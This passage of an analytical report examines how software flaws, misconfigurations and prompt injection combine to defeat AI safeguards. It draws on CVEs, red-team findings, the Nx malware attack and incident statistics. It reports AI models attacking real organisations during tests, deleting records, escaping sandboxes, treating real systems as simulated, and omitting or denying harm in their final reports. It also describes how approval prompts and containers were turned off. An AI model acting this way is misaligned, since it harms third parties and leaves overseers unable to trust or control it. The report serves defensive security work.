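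Both statements can be true, because some safeguards may have been off in the API without much affecting these answers. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which looks more like a failure to find current information than a failure to refuse. If IFPG's comparison is sound, the gap Anthropic pointed to is real but doesn't explain the error rate. But the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

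The gap is partly deliberate. Anthropic says it recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve Claude's answers to questions about how to vote, but companies that build on the API write their own instructions. Their users may not know that Claude has different safeguards in those companies' apps than on Claude.ai.

AI companies gave a similar explanation during the 2024 campaign. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google expected their work on voter information to show best in their consumer chatbots. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later. It is hard to tell how many voters the difference affects now. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts elections and voting at about 0.51% of US conversations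 on Claude.ai, which excludes questions people ask through other companies' products.

A user normally can't see which safeguards ran on an answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes running the guardrail inside a protected area of the computer that can produce evidence that the guardrail ran. This would expose a developer who claimed to use a filter but never ran it, though it wouldn't show that the filter's results were correct. The guardrail's code also has to be public, so a dishonest developer could practise getting around it. A flaw in the protected program could still let the agent bypass the check.

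### When the filter stops working

Microsoft says that if Azure's content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The service still reports success, and puts an error message in a separate part of the response. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, but those who don't will unknowingly show users unfiltered text. Microsoft gives no figure for how often this happens.

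There is a reasonable case for failing open, which means letting requests through when the filter is unavailable. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests when it is working, but is unavailable for one request in 1,000. If the assistant fails closed, rejecting every request the filter can't check, about 1,000 requests a day end in an error, and nearly all of them are harmless. If it fails open, the outages let through about one extra harmful request every eleven days, compared with the ten a day that the filter misses when it is working.

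These made-up figures show why a provider might fail open for a chatbot whose worst likely output is an offensive story. The risk is harder to accept if a single reply could help someone make a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that outages are unrelated to what people ask. An attacker who can cause an outage, or who notices one and waits for the next, could send most of their harmful requests while the filter is down.

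Failing closed can also be dangerous when the system controls something physical. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots that take commands from a language model. The gate rejects an ordinary action if the mission's signature is invalid, if its information is out of date, or if the checking software crashes. A network fault can therefore halt the robot's work, perhaps while it is holding something heavy. The design therefore approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force and asking a person for help. The robot's controller must never carry out the model's unchecked command just because the gate has crashed. For a chatbot, the equivalent of these emergency actions might be a fixed message with a crisis line's number.

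A gate that never crashes still has to decide what to do when it is unsure, and *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how much caution reduces availability. In one experiment, a gate checked the tool calls of an agent built on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small and now old model. The gate stayed fully available with a safety target of 0.70, but at 0.90 it was nearly closed, so the agent could do almost nothing. A stronger classifier, which decided which online comments to block, still handled most cases at 0.90. Raising the target reduced availability in all four areas tested, but by much less where the underlying classifier was good. The numbers would differ for current models, and they don't measure outages.

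### Open gateways and a login check that failed open

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that companies also use to apply guardrails, and it was one of the targets in the key-hunting campaign that Amazon recorded. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM deployments on the public internet and found that 9.6% of them, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no authentication.

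A default key appears in the software's own examples or settings, so it is not secret. Until its developers changed this, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator if the operator had not set up authentication. Administrators can create and edit the gateway's guardrails, so a stranger with that status can change them instead of writing a prompt to get past them. The provider's filters and the model's refusals still apply, as they do when a key is stolen.

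The scan covers only gateways that anyone on the internet can reach, and some of those may be test installations or decoys. The one-in-ten figure may therefore not hold for the many gateways inside company networks. Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on.

Wiz also found a flaw that affected gateways whose owners had set a proper key. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP interface had its own login check, which had to accept both LiteLLM's keys and logins for other services, such as GitHub. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry in a database of known flaws, explains that when a key failed the check, the software could replace it with an empty credential and continue. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) classifies this as both improper and missing authentication.

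Failing open is much harder to defend in LiteLLM's key check than in Azure's content filter. Azure's filter lets a request through when it can't produce a result, whereas LiteLLM continued even though its check had found that the key was invalid.

An intruder could then use any tools the company had made available to all users, which might include a database or a file store. These commands go straight to the tools and bypass the model completely, so any training the model may have had to refuse to delete a customer's records, for example, would not prevent the deletion. Wiz confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of public deployments and saw attackers use it against its honeypots. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it among flaws known to have been exploited. A patch is available.

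### The guardrail that ran an intruder's code

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails as short Python programs. A bank, for example, could write one that blocks any message containing an account number. The gateway runs these programs on its own server, so a guardrail can do anything the surrounding software permits.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), the LiteLLM gateway checked a guardrail's code and ran it in a sandbox during testing, but the functions for creating or updating a live guardrail lacked the same protection. An administrator could therefore run any code in the gateway, and so could a stranger if the deployment treated everyone as an administrator. Wiz found that this code had full control of the environment the gateway ran in. An intruder could read or alter every prompt and reply, since they all pass through the gateway, and could also take the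 stored keys. Version 1.82.0 fixes the flaw.

Security organizations disagree about how serious the flaw was. The software company Red Hat rates it 7.2 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-59821*, while the original advisory rated it 2.1. They used different versions of the scoring system, which may explain some of the gap. Red Hat says it scored the flaw higher because an attacker who can run code in the gateway can fully compromise it.

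The low score is understandable if only a few trusted people are administrators, but in some deployments anyone could become one. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes further flaws from 2026 that let an ordinary user become an administrator, and a way to escape the sandbox in the same guardrail feature. Red Hat's rating seems the better guide for a gateway on the public internet.

Updating LiteLLM doesn't fix everything Wiz found. An operator who kept the default key still has to change it. Wiz also reported that a feature for forwarding requests could expose cloud credentials to someone with administrator access. LiteLLM's developers don't consider this a vulnerability and haven't changed it, so the administrator's key remains as sensitive as the cloud credentials it could expose.

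### Checks that cover too little

Checking whether a program has a guardrail is much easier than checking whether the guardrail is enough. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, tried to measure whether guardrails were enough in 40 popular open-source agents. They examined 496 places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so one AI agent worked out which checks each call needed without seeing the code, and a second agent listed the checks the code contained. A third agent compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked every step.

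At 82% of these places, the program made checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers expected. Overall, 63% of those requirements were unmet. For 67% of the rules that applied to the prompt, the program stated the rule there but never checked that the model had followed it.

The documentation for Codewhale, a coding agent, called one feature "sandboxed", but the program ran Python code from the model's reply without a sandbox or a request for approval. The program checked the reply first, but only to see whether it contained code.

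The 5.3% figure reflects a strict standard, since a place fails if it misses a single requirement, and many of the gaps may be harmless. Weng and colleagues connected 114 of the gaps to a possible attack. They grouped these into 60 distinct mechanisms and got 38 to work in running software. A small code change stopped all 38 without retraining the model.

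## AI agents: ordinary bugs combined with model behaviour

All 40 programs that Weng and colleagues examined were agents. An agent usually holds passwords or keys for its user's accounts, reads material that strangers wrote, and can send messages, change files or run commands. Plenty of ordinary software does all three, but an agent uses a model to choose its next action, and a stranger's text can influence that choice.

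In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST, the US standards institute, points out that agents share some weaknesses with other software, such as faulty login checks and memory errors. Other weaknesses come from the model, and each kind can make the other worse. (CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

Suppose the study helper becomes an agent that reads class web pages and can log in to the school's records system for a student. A missing permission check lets anyone post comments on a class page. Without the agent, this bug would mostly lead to rude comments. But if the agent reads the page, an attacker can use a comment to deliver a prompt injection to an agent that has the student's login.

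An injection can also make a bug more dangerous. Suppose the records system has a flaw on a page that only logged-in students can open. The school might put off fixing it because outsiders can't reach the page. But the agent can open the page, so hidden instructions on any website it reads might send it there.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI found a combination of this kind in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so its team could learn how the product worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

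The team found two new software flaws. At first it thought the product's other security measures would stop an attacker from using them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which is prompt injection that gets an agent to act for the attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could access during that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

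CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used the flaws against real users.

CAISI's own specialists in cybersecurity and agent security initially judged the flaws harmless, which is more worrying than if a hurried product team had made the same mistake. Security teams have more bugs than they can fix at once, so they put off the ones that nobody seems able to exploit. Some of those decisions are wrong if an agent can reach a bug that an outsider can't.

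The 50% success rate is unusual for a software exploit, which tends to work reliably once someone has adapted it to a particular version. The inconsistency probably came from the model, which doesn't always respond to the same injected text in the same way. This would hardly hinder an attacker with many possible victims, and even against one victim, two independent attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success.

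Fixing the software or using a more resistant model could have stopped the attack. If the hijacking was the only uncertain step, a model that resisted injections as often as Astra did in OpenAI's 2026 tests would have cut the success rate to about one in 500. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because CAISI designed its attack for one product, while a broad test may include many weaker attacks. The software fix took a day and didn't depend on how the model responded.

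OpenAI doesn't describe the two flaws or give the number of attempts behind the success rate, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the attack was. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* confirms the collaboration. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

Exploiting these flaws depended on the model's behaviour, unlike the configuration flaws that the UK institute found in OpenAI's moderation, which let content through unchecked. Other agents have also had flaws that did not depend on the model's behaviour.

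### Approval prompts that an outsider could turn off

Many agents ask the user before doing something risky, such as running a command. Some also run commands in a container, a closed-off part of the computer, to limit the damage if the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. Both protections depend on settings, so an attacker who can change those settings can turn the protections off, just as an intruder with access to a prompt database can rewrite the system prompt.

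OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. It came out in November 2025, and by early February more than 149,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). By default, OpenClaw needed the user's approval before running dangerous commands, and users could also confine commands to a container.

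The maintainers' advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's control page. The page trusted a server address in a link and automatically sent the user's login token there. An attacker who got someone to click a malicious link could take the token, turn off the approval prompts and the container, and run commands on the victim's computer, even if OpenClaw accepted connections only from that computer.

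The maintainers fixed the flaw in a version released on January 30, 2026. The security company depthfirst explains in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that OpenClaw now asks for confirmation before connecting to a new address. The company also advised users to replace any token that might have leaked. None of the advisories mentions a real victim.

The attacker didn't need to find a flaw in the container, because the stolen token carried permission to switch it off. With a token that lacked this permission, a thief might still have read the victim's messages, but would have faced the same prompts and container as the model. The Hacker News quotes Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher credited with the discovery, as saying that users might expect too much of these defences, which OpenClaw's developers built to contain a misbehaving model, perhaps after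 a prompt injection, and not to stop someone logged in as the owner. The model played no part in the bypass, so training it to refuse more requests wouldn't have helped.

The agent in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could edit files in a programmer's project, including the one that held its own approval settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how a prompt injection could make the agent change those settings so that it no longer asked for permission. The attacker could then take over the programmer's machine.

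Microsoft, which owns GitHub, issued a patch. The flaw's entry in MITRE's public catalogue, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for OpenClaw's flaw. It is classified as command injection, an old category for programs that let outside text become part of a command.

The Copilot attack required both that the model follow a stranger's instructions and that the software let the model change its own restrictions. Preventing the model from changing its restrictions is a much more dependable fix than trying to ensure it never follows such instructions. Similarly, a company whose employees can raise their own spending limits would do better to remove that ability than to rely on them never falling for a fraudulent email.

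Amp, another coding agent, had the same flaw as Copilot. Embrace The Red had described it a few days earlier and warned that the pattern was not uncommon. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers found critical flaws during 2025 that exposed AI coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google to prompt injection. These were mostly discoveries by researchers, but the article also cites actual attacks seen by the security firm CrowdStrike. Several groups exploited a missing login check in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to steal credentials and install malicious software, all without needing prompt injection.

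### How often models refused in the Nx attack

An agent can also receive harmful requests from malicious software that is already on the user's computer. By then the attacker has got past the computer's ordinary security, but the model may still refuse the requests. In an August 2025 attack, malicious software sent such requests to agents on hundreds of machines.

Nx is a free tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. Attackers exploited an ordinary injection flaw in an automated GitHub workflow, which ran part of an outsider's text as a command. This let them steal the token that Nx's developers used to publish new versions. On August 26 they used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which stayed online for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for the Nx team.

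When a programmer installed one of these versions, it searched the computer for passwords and keys and published them in a public folder on the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for three AI coding tools, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, and asked any it found to list files that might be sensitive. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* quotes a researcher, McCarty, who sees this as a new form of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the victim's machine.

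The malware ran under the programmer's account, so its request reached the model as if the programmer had typed it. Resistance to prompt injection did not help, because it relies on the model treating the user's instructions differently from text in a web page or document. The malware also started the tools in modes that skip approval prompts. The main remaining safeguards were the model's tendency to refuse and any limits on which files the tool could read.

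Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which draws on data from more than a thousand of the victims, reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon's Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. The attackers changed the wording of the requests between versions. One version presented the search as authorized security testing, which seems to have prompted refusals instead of preventing them.

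A second count appears to show a much higher refusal rate. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found 366 systems where the malware had targeted AI tools. Only 95 (26%) produced the list of files. GitGuardian suggested that many of the tools had refused, and some explicitly refused to carry out what looked like a search for credentials.

But a missing list doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused. Wiz found that many requests failed because the tool had no working login, the account had run out of credit, or the user had never approved the mode that skips prompts. Even if all 366 systems had run Claude, and Claude had refused at the rate Wiz found, refusals would explain only about 90 of the 271 missing lists. This estimate is rough because the two companies studied different samples, but it suggests that most of the missing lists had other causes.

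By default, Gemini could read only the folder it was working in, which blocked almost a quarter of the malware's requests to it, about the same share that Claude refused. In many other cases, a tool followed the malware's instructions but searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI part of the attack succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases. Among the 20,000 files that part exposed, Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets. Conventional code did far more damage. In total, the attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets from more than 1,700 users. Each victim lost at least a GitHub token, which the malware could take without prompting a model.

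The attackers then used the GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public. They didn't need an AI model for this stage, so a model's refusal could not have stopped it. Wiz counted more than 6,700 newly exposed repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were still valid.

GitGuardian calls the refusals an unintentional but valuable security control, and they did protect some people's files. The malware appears to have prompted each tool only once per run, so a refusal usually ended the attempt, whereas a person could have reworded the request. But this attacker didn't need the model to get the most valuable secrets. Refusals would matter more in an attack that couldn't work without the model, such as one that needed it to write a new exploit for each victim's system.

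The models of August 2025 are now old, and both refusal rates and attackers' wording have probably changed. The Nx team's fixes are less dated because they don't depend on a model. The team replaced its permanent publishing token with a system that ties each release to the official build process, and a person now has to approve every release. The team detected the malicious versions because they lacked a signature showing where they were built, but the public registry still let people install unsigned packages.

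### A test environment left open to the internet

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 involved no attacker. AI companies test a model's hacking ability with an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a fictional organization's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually run it without the production filters, so the exercise is safe only if the test environment is cut off from real systems.

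Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how that isolation failed in exercises run by its testing partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude models then got into the real systems of three organizations, which had ordinary flaws such as weak passwords and missing login requirements.

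In the most damaging incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. By its July disclosure, the company had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. We can learn little from this rate about how a model behaves once it is online, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection. The review also missed some runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, with the same wrong setting at the same partner. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious.

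Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and no system monitored the runs closely enough to stop them. The usual filters could have provided another layer, since Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

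Monitoring would have been less dependable. Anthropic tried a newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed one of those three. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor would have run correctly, but on false information from the model it was supposed to check.

### How much was the models' fault?

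Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). This was a reasonable first reading, because the models had been told to break into something and falsely assured that nothing around them was real.

The company revised this view in September. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic reran parts of the test involving Claude Mythos 5 and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

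Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic had cited this in July as an encouraging sign, but in most reruns the same model continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

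Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with a similar fault. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A failure rate of about 30% is still too high for a company to rely on the model if it leaves another connection open.

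The incidents still count as a configuration failure. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A model with no route to the internet can't attack a real company, however badly it reasons. The models' behaviour affected how much harm the open connection caused. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents.

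The wording of the prompt made the wrong setting more dangerous. The prompt described the environment by saying "You do not have internet access", which became false when the configuration failed. A model that then found itself online had some reason to conclude that the internet it saw was fake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write such limits as instructions, such as "Do not access the internet". An instruction still applies when a setting is wrong, but it only works if the model follows it.

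On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Correct settings would not have been enough to prevent this incident, which led Anthropic to check its own tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* adds that the agents combined several weaknesses, including credentials that had leaked online. The agents found and used the flaws themselves, so no outsider had to find them or write an injection.

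Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and it has unreleased models try to break out so that it can fix the flaws they find. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

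## How often ordinary flaws are the way in

The cases so far show that an ordinary flaw can get someone past a safeguard, but not how often this happens compared with jailbreaks. No public dataset measures this, because nobody systematically collects safeguard failures. Researchers have counted related things instead, such as bug reports, faulty apps and accidents involving agents. Most of the bug reports describe ordinary software faults. The accidents are harder to interpret because most involved no attacker.

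### What developers complain about

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied security problems that developers discussed in public. They gathered posts from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to models there, then used a keyword search and a trained classifier to find 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They read a random sample of 753. One researcher labelled the problems and solutions in each post, a second reviewed the label definitions, and all three revised them until they agreed. They didn't measure how often two people labelling independently would agree, so the totals may depend partly on one person's judgement.

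| Where the problem lay | Mentions of problems | Share | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 22% | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 11% | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

The 945 mentions are not a count of security holes, because one post can contain several mentions and 325 of them are compatibility faults, such as a program that crashes on a file type it doesn't recognize. Without the compatibility faults, system and software problems make up 52% of the total and model problems 14%.

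The model category also includes problems other than jailbreaks, such as models that repeat themselves endlessly until the service crashes. Only 63 mentions concern a model's inputs, which is where prompt injection belongs. A complaint about an easily bypassed prompt injection detector is counted as a problem with external tools, although the detector is a model.

The choice of forum probably matters more than any of this. Developers go to these sites to get broken code fixed, so someone who has jailbroken a commercial chatbot has little reason to file a bug report there. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to closed models.

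### A scan of nearly a million apps

Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope let developers publish a model with a web page for using it. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined how these platforms control access and scanned 972,546 public apps, 938,602 of them on Hugging Face.

All three platforms had apps exposed to access-control flaws. Hugging Face let any user read the running logs of any public app, even though its website showed the log button only to the developer. Replicate also exposed logs, but only to someone who had a task's long random identifier. On Hugging Face and Replicate, 65 apps relied on a password written in their code, which outsiders could download. One was a university's tool for recommending majors, and its password opened a page of students' submissions.

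The scanner also flagged 936 apps that seemed to write their secrets into logs, and 1,442 places where a user's input might run as a command. Most of the cases the researchers checked by hand were false alarms. They confirmed 94 of 500 suspected leaks and 83 of 300 suspected injection flaws. If the unchecked cases are similar, there are about 175 real leaks and 400 real injection flaws. Far more apps, 139,475 or 14%, used versions of a popular web toolkit with known flaws that could let an outsider run code. That count is based on version numbers, so it doesn't show that each app was exploitable.

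Gu and colleagues excluded prompt injection, so their study can't show whether it is more or less common than these flaws. They also didn't test whether the flaws affected behavioural safeguards.

### Incidents sorted by cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, come closer to comparing causes. They collected 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an AI agent's action caused harm or served an attacker. Two AI models labelled the cause of each incident, and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with all the labels.

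Researchers demonstrated 89 of the attacks on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use, only two involved prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker. In a typical case without an attacker, an agent deleted the wrong database or published something private while doing what its user asked.

Prompt injection is therefore much more prominent in research than in reported harm. This doesn't show that ordinary security flaws caused the rest of the harm, because Wang and colleagues counted an incident only if the agent chose the harmful action, and they excluded those caused by the vendor's own infrastructure. The theft of 29 keys at Comet wouldn't count, nor would a jailbroken chatbot that only produced text.

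Two leaders of OWASP's project on language-model risks also compared a survey of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public records (Lambros and Wilson, 2026, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*). The practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 risks. It ranked 12th in the records, although any rank from 4th to 18th was plausible after correcting for labelling errors.

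Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. Also, about 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which aren't meant to record every bad answer a model gives. For its final list, OWASP gave the practitioners' votes three times the weight of the data, and prompt injection stayed at the top.

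### Why these counts mislead

Breaches are easier to report than harmful outputs. A company that loses personal data may have a legal duty to disclose it, but usually has no similar duty when its chatbot answers a forbidden question. Breaches are also easier to verify, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a report by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses. Testers can usually reproduce a traditional flaw and agree on its severity, but a harmful answer may not appear again when they repeat the prompt, and people may disagree about whether it was harmful. The report gives no count of how many products failed for each reason.

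Exposed servers are easy to count because a scanner can find them from outside. A scanner can't detect a successful jailbreak, and the provider may have the only record of it. The large totals for open Ollama servers therefore partly reflect how easy those servers are to count.

Security companies also choose what to publish. CodeWall and Cathedral both had something to sell and chose targets that would attract attention. Academics have a similar incentive to publish new attacks on well-known products, which may help explain why prompt injection made up 85% of the demonstrations that Wang and colleagues found. Publication bias can therefore skew the evidence in either direction.

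Even a detailed report may not show whether a safeguard failed. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 public security notices on GitHub and found that the standard form has no field for whether a model was involved. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports seldom give the model's version, its system prompt or the earlier conversation. They corrected 76 of their 253 original records after checking better sources. An agent's own account is no substitute for these details, because when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incidents as tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

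The answer also depends on what counts as an incident. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft alleges that thieves took keys from several customers and then got thousands of forbidden images past its filters, which could count as a handful of key thefts or thousands of filter failures. Jailbreaks probably far outnumber break-ins if every successful prompt counts, because anyone with an ordinary account can attempt one, but the answer could be quite different if only serious, confirmed incidents count. No public figures are available for either count.

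### The case for ordinary application security

Many security engineers would say that AI products have familiar flaws, which companies should fix in the usual ways. The GitHub notices support this, as Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness in them. The most common weaknesses were running outside text as code or commands and loading stored data unsafely. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that flaws in language-model software have a similar mix of causes to those in conventional software.

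In a typical example from the Microsoft team, an AI service for processing video used an outdated component, which let an attacker send it a malicious file and possibly reach internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network, and didn't need to change the model.

Long-standing security practices would also have prevented much of the harm that agents did without an attacker. In 44 of Wang and colleagues' 72 real-world cases, the agent either acted on the wrong target or used a power that nothing limited. Companies have long kept new employees away from live databases to prevent such mistakes. When the researchers rebuilt incidents and ran five models on them, differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. This suggests that changing what an agent can access will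 often help more than switching to another model.

But known practice doesn't stop jailbreaks, and the GitHub data says little about them, because people write security notices about code.

### The case that the model is the lasting weakness

Prompt injection, unlike a missing login check, has no complete fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, and that a model given private information could reveal it. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it.

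The developers' posts fit this argument. Nguyen and colleagues found about two solutions for every five system and software problems, but only one for every five model problems. Developers often worked around a model's weakness by rewording a prompt or adding a filter, because they couldn't repair the model itself.

Recent tests make the weakness look less serious in practice. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 published prompt injection attacks on real products, and the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. Across all their tests involving untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions.

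These results probably make the models look more secure than they are. The attacks were already public, so developers had time to train against them, and in about a third of the logged sessions the injected text never reached the model. A real attacker would also adjust the text after each failure. Still, a weakness can be permanent without being the main cause of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a widespread problem in software in the early 2000s and that engineers have since largely contained but not eliminated.

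### The case for testing both together

If an attack needs both a software flaw and a model that follows the attacker's instructions, separate teams may each conclude that their part is safe. This nearly happened with ChatGPT Agent, when CAISI's testers at first thought other protections made its two software flaws harmless. In a similar attack on another product, Microsoft's team used prompt injection to discover the product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone would have shown that it followed injected instructions, but not that those instructions could expose users' data.

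Some of the attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt failed because they lacked a detail of the original product. In four of them, the missing detail was that the product automatically loaded images in the agent's replies, which could send private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. Once the researchers restored the missing details, 8 of the 11 incidents that needed one produced the reported harm in at least one model. A product team could have blocked the image leaks by changing how it displayed replies, even if the model still followed the injected text.

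The GitHub notices also include many mixed cases. Shifat and colleagues studied 100 notices closely and assigned more than one type of AI risk to 37. One notice was correctly labelled as code injection, but the label didn't show that the attack could run through a prompt template. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* found that 65.9% of the flaws that needed a model to work involved injection or running code, while conventional flaws were spread much more widely across types. The danger is greatest where software executes a model's output.

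In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of the long-term problems caused by engineering shortcuts in AI systems. They concluded that the literature mostly treats safety and security separately.

Joint testing is the best-supported approach for agents, but it is slow and needs people who understand both models and conventional security. It isn't needed to find leaked keys and hard-coded passwords like those Gu and colleagues found with a scanner. The study helper's owners should start with a similar scan, and if the helper is a simple chatbot, they could test the model's refusals separately. Once it can read class pages and open students' records, they would need to put a malicious comment on a test page and see what the whole system does.

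## Designs that keep safeguards working after a breach

Testing a whole system can reveal that one flaw defeats several safeguards, but preventing this depends on the system's design. AI companies rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one failure doesn't let everything through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everyone recommends layers of protection but nobody works out how much each layer helps.

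Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. Now suppose two of the layers run on one server, and there is a 1% chance that an intruder has taken it over and switched both off. The share that gets through becomes 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is about 0.2%, or double. The table compares other arrangements using the same made-up numbers.

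| Arrangement | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no chance of a break-in | 0.10% |
| 1% chance of a break-in that disables one layer | 0.11% |
| 1% chance of a break-in that disables two | 0.20% |
| 1% chance of a break-in that disables all three | 1.10% |
| Four layers, 1% chance of a break-in that disables three | 0.11% |

Adding a fourth filter to the shared server helps about as much as moving an existing filter somewhere safe, and the move may well be cheaper. These averages also assume that harmful requests arrive at random times, but an intruder who has switched off two filters will send their requests while they are off, when 10% get through.

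### Layers that miss the same things

Layers can also fail together without a break-in if they have the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models behave as intended and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of the ways they could fail. Their analysis was theoretical and didn't cover filters or logins.

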